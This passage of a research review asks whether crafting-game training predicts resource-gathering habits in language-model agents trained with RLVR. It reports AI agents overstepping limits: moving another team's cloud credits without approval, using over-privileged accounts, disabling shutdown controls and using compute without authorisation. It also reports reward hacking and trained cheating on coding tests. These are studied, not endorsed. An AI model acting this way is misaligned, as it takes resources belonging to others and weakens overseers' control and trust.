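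Surplus is hard to count when an agent has to search for ore, because it may need extra food and a spare pickaxe in case the search takes a long time. *EviCraft* has a switch that controls whether the agent's functions can detect ore through rock, which could help separate a reserve from a habit. An agent that stocks up because it doesn't know where the ore is should carry less when its functions can detect it. If it carries the same amount either way, that uncertainty doesn't explain its stockpile. Yi and colleagues report milestones and kinds of items rather than quantities, so this comparison hasn't been made yet.

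### Scores in Crafter and NetHack

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on six games, including Crafter and NetHack. In Crafter, an agent's progress is the share of the 22 achievements it unlocks in an episode. In NetHack, progress depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the agent reaches, which the benchmark converts into the share of human games that were won from a similar point.

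In the first tests, GPT-4o reached 33% in Crafter, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board*. In NetHack, o1-preview had the best result, at 1.5%. GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, although it correctly described such food as dangerous when asked, so lack of knowledge wasn't the only obstacle.

By mid-2026 the figures were higher, especially in Crafter. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from StructAgent, reproduces the leaderboard's values for several models and adds its own. Its agent uses Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller model, and keeps notes in files. Another language model reviewed the agent's games and improved how it kept those notes.

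| Agent | Crafter, % | NetHack, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.0 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with files | 25.0 | 0.4 |
| The same with improved note-keeping | 51.4 | 1.9 |

These models are no longer the newest, so the table shows the least that current ones can do. Under the usual protocol, each agent plays ten Crafter episodes and five NetHack games, so small differences mean little. Gemini 3 Pro's 57.3% amounts to between 12 and 13 achievements. Naderi and colleagues' PPO agent did far better after much longer training in Craftax-Classic, but it read the game's state directly and could play for longer.

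NetHack scores rise further when an agent can search a complete record of its play. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a coding agent that writes programs to search a log of every action and observation. Its best single game reached 25.7%, and its best game within a series of five reached 40.8%, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published game. Every game in a series began from the same conditions and the agent kept its log, so it could learn from earlier deaths. These are also best results rather than averages, so they shouldn't be compared with the leaderboard's figures.

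Gathering is very different evidence in Crafter and NetHack because the two are scored differently. Crafter mostly rewards gathering and making things, so an agent that collects materials there is doing the task. BALROG's NetHack measure gives no credit for food, armour or gold, so picking up an item raises the score only if it helps the character go deeper or gain experience. Fox and colleagues included the agent's inventory in its observations and have released logs, so someone could count how many items it picked up and never used. Even then, an agent that hoarded scrolls might be following advice from a strategy guide in its training data.

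### Prompts that ask for as much as possible

Some experiments make collection the goal. *Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera on large groups of Minecraft agents, first tested how many different items individual agents could acquire. The 25 agents started with empty inventories, too far apart to meet, and were told to explore and gather items. After 30 minutes they had an average of 17 different items each. The count ranged from fewer than five for some agents to 30 to 40 for the best, largely because some started in rich countryside and others in caves.

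A larger test ran 49 agents for four hours. Their combined collection levelled off at about 320 kinds of item, roughly a third of the 1,000 or so in the game. The agents had found diamonds within about half an hour, so an early failure to make tools didn't cause the plateau.

The count rises only when an agent obtains a kind of item that no agent has had before, and those become rarer and harder to make. The plateau therefore doesn't mean that the agents had decided they had enough, since an agent could have kept cutting logs for the last three hours without changing the total. Even a chest full of logs wouldn't have shown a general gathering habit, because the agents were told to gather items and given no stopping point.

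*EviCraft* includes a more precise version of this task, which asks for as many distinct kinds of item as possible in two hours of game time. Kimi K3.1 Pro obtained an average of 136.8 kinds when it had information only about what had been in view, and 171.9 when its functions could also detect what was behind rock. An item still counts after the agent uses or loses it, so the agent has no reason to keep a second one unless a recipe needs it. The task is therefore more useful for studying surplus than an instruction to gather items. An agent that ended with 300 spare cobblestones would have collected something the prompt didn't ask for, although much of the stone might be a by-product of tunnelling.

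The wording of a prompt therefore sets the agent's goal, much as a reward scheme does in reinforcement learning. If the prompt asks for one pickaxe, logs are only a means of making it. If it asks for as many kinds of item as possible, the first log also counts toward the goal. If it asks the agent to gather items, every log can count. But the designer can change the wording without retraining the agent.

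### Whether the agents stop at enough

An agent that works out what to gather from its goal should need no wood if the goal is to find water. If it follows that calculation, it is one of the agents that gather only when gathering is useful. But in a system like StructAgent, much of this restraint comes from the surrounding program, which removes unnecessary steps and ends each remaining step once the inventory holds the required number of items. Such an agent may therefore walk past a tree because the program gave its language model no option to gather the wood.

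The agents that finished Minecraft in October 2026 had more freedom. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon in a newly generated world on easy difficulty. The agents controlled their characters through Mineflayer and wrote every program themselves. Nobody supplied a recipe list, a plan or a rule about how much to collect, though the model had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training. The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

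The dragon lives in the End, and opening the portal to it took twelve Eyes of Ender. Each eye requires one ender pearl, which players get from monsters called Endermen. After five and a half hours, the agents had 15 pearls in a shared chest. They later threw two eyes to find the portal and placed twelve in it. A thrown eye can break, so three spare pearls are about what a careful planner would allow. The paper doesn't give the total number of pearls collected or the amount of wood, iron or food left over, so this is one favourable example rather than a measurement.

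The deaths also justify keeping more in reserve than a single perfect run would need, such as a chest of spare pickaxes and armour. On average, each agent died about once every 11 minutes, and a character's belongings usually drop where it dies. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve eyes, and a teammate reached the eyes two and a half minutes before they would have vanished.

The agents' behaviour after the win is better evidence of whether they stop gathering. The session continued for about a day after the dragon died, but the agents ran only 56 more programs, compared with about 100 an hour before. They had the time, tools and materials to keep gathering, so the drop suggests they had no strong tendency to do so. However, this is a single run, and Faldor and colleagues don't report what those 56 programs did. The drop could also have occurred because the set-up stopped prompting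 the agents once they had met the goal.

An agent should also stop gathering when it can't reach its goal. Working backward can reveal this, because the chain of ingredients ends at one that the agent doesn't have and can't make or find. Plancraft, a set of Minecraft crafting problems that Gautier Dagan and colleagues published in 2024, includes some with no solution. The agent works from a fixed inventory and can't collect more, so Plancraft can test whether it recognises that an item can't be made, but not whether it would then stop gathering.

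## What game tech trees can predict about training language-model agents

A language model that repairs software or manages a company's cloud servers may need computing time, credits, accounts or access to files. Crafting games can help predict how it will treat these resources only if its training resembles a game in the ways that affect gathering.

Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, in which a program checks the result automatically, for example by running software tests. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, works without a critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts:

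$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_j$ is the reward for attempt $j$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that task. Every action in attempt $j$ receives the same advantage, $A_j$. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, had their models attempt each task eight times. If four attempts pass and earn 1 point each while the other four earn nothing, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each action then has an advantage of +1 in a passing attempt and −1 in a failing one.

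### How the two kinds of training differ

The table compares a game such as Crafter with typical coding and office tasks, feature by feature. The last column gives the setting where a general gathering habit seems more likely to form, judging by that feature alone.

| Feature | Crafting game | Coding or office task | Habit more likely in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for resources | Most goals require materials | The developer supplies most of what the agent needs | The game |
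| Reward for collecting | Often a point for the first of each item | Usually only for the finished task | The game |
| Penalty for surplus | A short delay to later rewards | Often none within the limit on turns | Coding and office tasks |
| Ownership | Everything is free to take | Some resources belong to other people | The game |
| Length | Hundreds or thousands of steps | Often a few dozen turns or fewer in experiments | Unclear |
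| Starting knowledge | None, if the agent learns from scratch | A great deal of text about supplies, property and waste | Coding and office tasks, though restraint is easier to learn there too |

In Crafter, 13 of the 22 achievements require wood, whereas a coding agent usually starts with most of what it needs. *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's report on its ROME model, describes training tasks that come with a working software environment and tests that check the result. The agent rarely has to obtain money, accounts or extra computing power to pass those tests. An agent therefore has more opportunity to form a habit of collecting materials in Crafter, but the game's designers made gathering necessary, so finding the habit there wouldn't show that coding tasks also produce it.

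Information is an exception, since a coding agent has to read files on nearly every task. If training did give it a gathering habit, the first sign might be that it opens far more files than it needs.

Crafter also directly rewards collecting the first log, which makes collecting more likely but harder to interpret. Software tests reward only working code, so direct reward couldn't explain why a coding agent collected credits that no test rewarded. This reasoning holds only if the tests are sound. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that coding agents in training obtained the reference solutions directly instead of working out their own, after which the developers added safeguards. In that case, the reward favoured acquiring the solutions, although the agents had an immediate use for them.

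Training can penalize unnecessary gathering less in coding tasks than in games. In a game, discounting lowers the value of rewards that wasted steps delay, but GRPO, as written above, has no discount. Suppose one attempt passes after opening three necessary files, and another passes after opening those three and twenty more. Both receive an advantage of +1, so training reinforces all 23 file openings in the second attempt. The extra openings lower the reward only if they confuse the agent or make it run out of turns. Xi and colleagues set the turn limit between 5 and 30, depending on the environment.

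Even so, training can make an agent finish sooner. After training on the easier tasks in BabyAI, a simple grid world, one of Xi and colleagues' models averaged 4.2 turns per episode, down from 10.8. Part of the drop probably came from its higher success rate, because a failing agent often keeps going until it reaches the turn limit. The average therefore doesn't show how many unnecessary actions training removed.

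Nothing in Crafter belongs to anyone else, so an agent trained there never has to leave a useful object alone for its owner. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes a different situation in office work, where several agents share a company's systems. Operators tell each agent which resources are its responsibility, but the platform gives it much broader permissions. If training checks only the final result, it will reward an agent that gets there by using another team's resources. If training also penalizes using those resources, the agent can learn to leave them alone, which it would not learn in Crafter.

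*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites tests in which coding agents asked for permissions a task didn't need and left out ones it did, and other tests in which models gave their helper agents too much access to a workspace. A drive to acquire access would explain only the excess, while imprecise planning would also explain the omissions, as it did for Minecraft agents that sometimes cut too few logs.

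Both long and short tasks could encourage stockpiling. A reserve is useful only if the agent has time to use it, so there is more reason to stock up in a task that lasts for days than in one that ends after 15 turns. But a coding task usually ends when the agent submits its work, so the agent gets little experience of having enough resources, as in the short episodes of Monster Gridworld.

The last difference is that language models are pretrained on text before reinforcement learning begins. A network trained only on Crafter may have no concept of a useful material apart from trees, stone and ore. A language model's training text covers budgets, theft, shortages and waste, and the model can recognise an unfamiliar kind of credit as something to spend. A habit learned with one resource could therefore spread more easily to others, and so could a lesson about leaving resources alone. *From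 Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports strong transfer from maths, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, and very little from abstract logic, which is rarer.

Thorstad expects this knowledge to make language models less likely to repeat the mistake of the mice in Keys and Chests. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, it answered that hoarding keys would be counterproductive. The answer shows that the model understood the game, but agents don't always act on what they know. GPT-4o's deaths from rotten food in NetHack are an example.

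### Language models trained on games

Xi and colleagues tested what carries over from a game by training two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items. They then tested both models in four environments that neither had trained on. During training, the models earned a reward only for completing the whole task, which makes TextCraft closer to coding than Crafter is. The table gives average scores out of 100 before and after the training.

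| Environment | Smaller model, before | Smaller model, after | Larger model, before | Larger model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | 14.5 | 73.9 | 33.6 | 80.9 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 15.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| SearchQA (answering questions by searching) | 23.7 | 22.2 | 31.2 | 32.2 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 13.2 | 11.0 | 26.6 | 31.5 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 61.8 | 63.7 | 67.0 | 78.0 |

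In the four unfamiliar environments, the smaller model lost 0.66 points on average and the larger one gained 6.65, its best result after training on any single environment. The larger model improved most at shopping and in the grid world, neither of which involves crafting, so it may have learned something broad, such as how to give valid commands over several turns. But Xi and colleagues measured success rather than how much the agents collected, so the gain isn't evidence of a gathering habit.

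Training on BabyAI gave a clearer example of a routine tied to one environment. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on the list. WebShop provides no such list, and the larger model's score there fell from 28.6 to about 10 after it was trained on BabyAI.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing a box to a target. The model's success rate fell from 34.4% to 15.0% in WebShop and from 25.8% to 20.5% in ALFWorld. It had learned to shop only shortly before, in 20 steps of reinforcement learning, which probably made the skill easy to lose. For a version first trained on example runs from both environments, the WebShop success rate fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%.

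According to *GlyphBench* (2026), however, an earlier study by Hu and colleagues in 2025 found that training on Sokoban or Tetris improved a model's performance in other games, planning problems and WebShop. So even for one puzzle game and one shopping test, studies disagree on whether training on the game helps or hurts performance on the test.

A game's lack of realism doesn't seem to be what limits transfer. Liu and colleagues found that training on Sokoban preserved other skills better than training on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They attribute this to Sokoban's longer plans and more detailed descriptions. A crafting game with a long tech tree could offer both.

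The Sokoban-trained model reached 24.8% in WebShop, instead of 15.0%, when about half of its training episodes included irrelevant details in the descriptions. It apparently became better at ignoring useless information. Practice among useless objects might likewise teach an agent to leave them alone, as the mice learned to do in mazes with plentiful keys.

NetHack would be more informative to train on than Crafter, because its players can skip most gathering. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.1-8B that was trained on NetHack and then attempted separate tasks in MiniHack, which uses the same game engine. Its success rate rose from 12.2% to 24.8% when it controlled each move, and from 56.5% to 61.8% when it could call ready-made skills. When it controlled each move, nearly all the improvement came from corridor tasks. The agent had evidently become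 better at finding its way, but these results don't show whether it picked up more food or armour.

Some skills don't carry over at all. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes small models trained to choose actions from images, using data from Roblox games in three categories: combat, obstacle courses, and survival. When the training data left out the category being tested, the models scored zero in combat and close to random play in the other two. Adding obstacle-course data made the models worse at the survival game, because they kept moving forward and fell sooner. A gathering routine learned in one game could likewise do harm in another without being a general habit.

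### When software training rewards the wrong thing

A behaviour that training rewards directly may spread further. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two models with reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on coding tasks. It then tested them, without the tools available in training, on other coding problems whose tests conflicted with the instructions. One model cheated on 52% of these problems and the other on 13%, although both had rarely cheated before. After ordinary coding training, the corresponding figures were 0.5% and 6.4%.

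The comparison involves cheating rather than resource gathering, and both the training and the test involved code. But it still supports the distinction between rewarded and unrewarded means. A developer who rewards an agent for acquiring credits or permissions has more reason to worry about the behaviour spreading than one who rewards only finished work.

Agents can also use resources in ways no one requested without being rewarded for it. *Let It Flow*, a paper from Alibaba, reports that an agent used computing resources without authorisation during reinforcement learning, for purposes its tasks neither requested nor required. To find out whether training created a habit, one would have to compare the agent with the same model before training, on the same tasks.

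### Shortcuts in simulated office work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten finished language models in simulated workplaces. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that could help to complete the job. Three of the shortcuts involved resources:

- moving cloud credits from another team without approval from the finance department;
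- submitting a job through an account with more privileges than the assigned one;
- transferring tokens into a restricted reserve so that an audit would pass.

The other four shortcuts were overriding maintenance controls, disabling cost and shutdown controls, keeping a virtual machine running, and leaving hidden notes for later sessions. The prompts didn't mention any of them, but the agents could discover them from the files and tools.

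The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for 1,680 runs in total. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The next table shows how many of those runs came from each version. The paper gives the counts for the first and last rows, and the others follow from its published differences and the total.

| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate, % |
|---|---|---|
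| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9 |
| The same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 | 1.4 |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 | 6.7 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6 |

In 18 of the 86 cases, the rules allowed the shortcut, so the 5.1% isn't a rate of rule-breaking. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, the agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2.0%. Three tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases, and only one of these, the transfer of credits, was mainly about a resource, so the 5.1% doesn't measure how often agents acquired resources either.

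The two versions with a permitted shortcut come closest to testing for a general habit. The rules were the same in both, but the agents used the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. An agent with a general habit should have kept using it. The result fits agents that gather only when it helps, although it combines shortcuts involving resources with those involving shutdown controls and the other kinds.

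Blocking the official route increased the rate at which agents took the rule-breaking shortcut by 15.7 points. Agents then had to either break a rule or leave the task unfinished, and they usually didn't take the shortcut. Telling them that the stakes were critical made no difference. The size of the effect may be specific to these tasks, because blocking the route also changed which technical skills agents needed to finish.

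In one pair of recorded runs, two agents had tried the official measures and were still 500 cloud credits short. GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's account and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. GLM-5.1 had no right to the credits, but it took only what the task required, so it had no surplus. Crafter can only show whether an agent gathers a surplus, which is a separate problem from taking resources without authorisation.

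Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also examined each of the 86 cases, with help from other language models, and judged that 83 were real attempts to complete the task by a shortcut. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, which again suggests that it turned to the shortcut because it was stuck.

The models differed greatly in how often they took the shortcut. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases. If usefulness alone determined behaviour, models that could all complete the tasks should have taken the shortcut at more similar rates.

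Small changes to the instructions made even the Gemini models take the shortcut much less often. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most cases, they took it in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Three changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder to report obstacles, a clearer statement of the rule, and an approved way to record that the task was blocked. These rates are imprecise because there were only 18 runs per condition, but all three effects were in the same direction.

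An earlier study by Mia Hopman and colleagues looked at resource acquisition and self-preservation in realistic situations. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe the rates of these behaviors in that study as also low, and very sensitive to prompts that encouraged the model to act independently. Their own tasks were short and had no live users, so neither set of results shows how often to expect these behaviors in real use.

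### How one model changed during RLVR

Tests of finished models can't show which part of training produced a behaviour. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval to test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It contains 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. None of the categories is resource acquisition. Another language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour being tested.

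*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these scenarios to follow OLMo-3-7B-Think through its training, since OLMo's developers release saved copies from several stages. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers through direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally trained with RLVR. The table shows the share of answers that the main judge counted as instrumental, and how often a second judge model agreed.

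| Stage | Instrumental answers of 76 | Rate, % | 95% interval | Judges agree, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0 | 15.8–35.5 | 75.0 |
| After DPO, just before RLVR | 29 | 38.2 | 27.6–48.7 | 64.5 |
| RLVR step 175 | 26 | 34.2 | 23.7–44.7 | 65.8 |
| RLVR step 200 | 35 | 46.1 | 34.2–57.9 | 55.3 |
| RLVR step 275 | 29 | 38.2 | 27.6–48.7 | 61.8 |
| RLVR step 800 | 17 | 22.4 | 13.2–31.6 | 77.6 |
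| End of RLVR | 9 | 11.8 | 5.3–19.7 | 88.2 |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise in instrumental answers from 25.0% to a peak of 46.1%, then a fall to 11.8%. But more than half of the rise came before RLVR began. The peak is six answers above the level at the end of DPO, and the rate had returned to that level by step 275. The two judges also agreed least at the peak, only slightly more often than if each had tossed a coin. So the evidence that RLVR initially increased instrumental answers is weak.

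The later fall is easier to believe because it amounts to 20 answers since DPO and continues over several saved copies. Alparslan and colleagues tested the decline from the imitation stage to the end and reported p-values between 0.009 and 0.03, which differ slightly between parts of the paper. A larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end.

But the percentages may exaggerate how much the model changed. An answer counts as instrumental if it scores at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Between the imitation stage and the end of training, the share of instrumental answers fell by about half, but the average score fell by only about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or somewhat under 1,000 words. If the model's reasoning became longer during RLVR, this limit may have cut off more answers before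 they reached a plan.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a model trained to give correct answers in maths and code has little reason to acquire resources or protect itself. That fits the comparison with games, since most maths and code tasks can be solved without collecting anything. But the model only wrote about what it would do, and none of the scenarios offered it a resource to take. The study is evidence that this RLVR run didn't end with more instrumental answers, but it doesn't show whether training on long tasks that require resources would have the same result.

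### What the games add to these tests

In the workplace and OLMo studies, the tested agents rarely took shortcuts, and took them mostly when they were useful. These results don't depend on Crafter. Crafting games suggest which mixtures of training tasks could make an agent collect too much, but neither study varied that mixture.

Suppose a coding agent trains mainly on tasks that need a more powerful computer and is rewarded only for passing the tests. Keys and Chests and Monster Gridworld suggest that it may then request the computer even for a one-line correction, much as the mice kept fetching keys. Adding tasks that don't need the computer should weaken this behaviour only if unnecessary requests reduce the reward, perhaps by using up turns.

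The games don't give a reliable estimate of how many contrary tasks are needed, since the mice needed a much larger share of altered levels than the agent in CoinRun did. A language model might need fewer because it already understands what a computer is for, or more because GRPO doesn't discount a delayed success.

The games also give little basis for predicting whether an agent that requests computers would go on to request money or access rights, because the mice had no broader knowledge that could connect keys with other resources. The games can't predict whether an agent would respect ownership either.

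An experimenter could test the prediction by training copies of one language model on the same kind of coding task:

1. In one group, every task needs the more powerful computer. In other groups, 1%, 10% or 50% of the tasks don't.
2. All groups earn a reward only for passing the tests, and each request uses one turn.
3. After training, every copy receives small tasks that need no extra resources. It can request the computer, and also a kind of storage credit that never appeared in training.
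4. The experimenter counts both kinds of request and compares them with the counts for the original model.

If requests increased for the computer but not the storage credits, that would suggest a routine learned from the training tasks. An increase for both would be evidence of a general habit, provided the model could tell that neither was useful. A separate run with a rule reserving the storage credits for another team would show whether the agent respects ownership.
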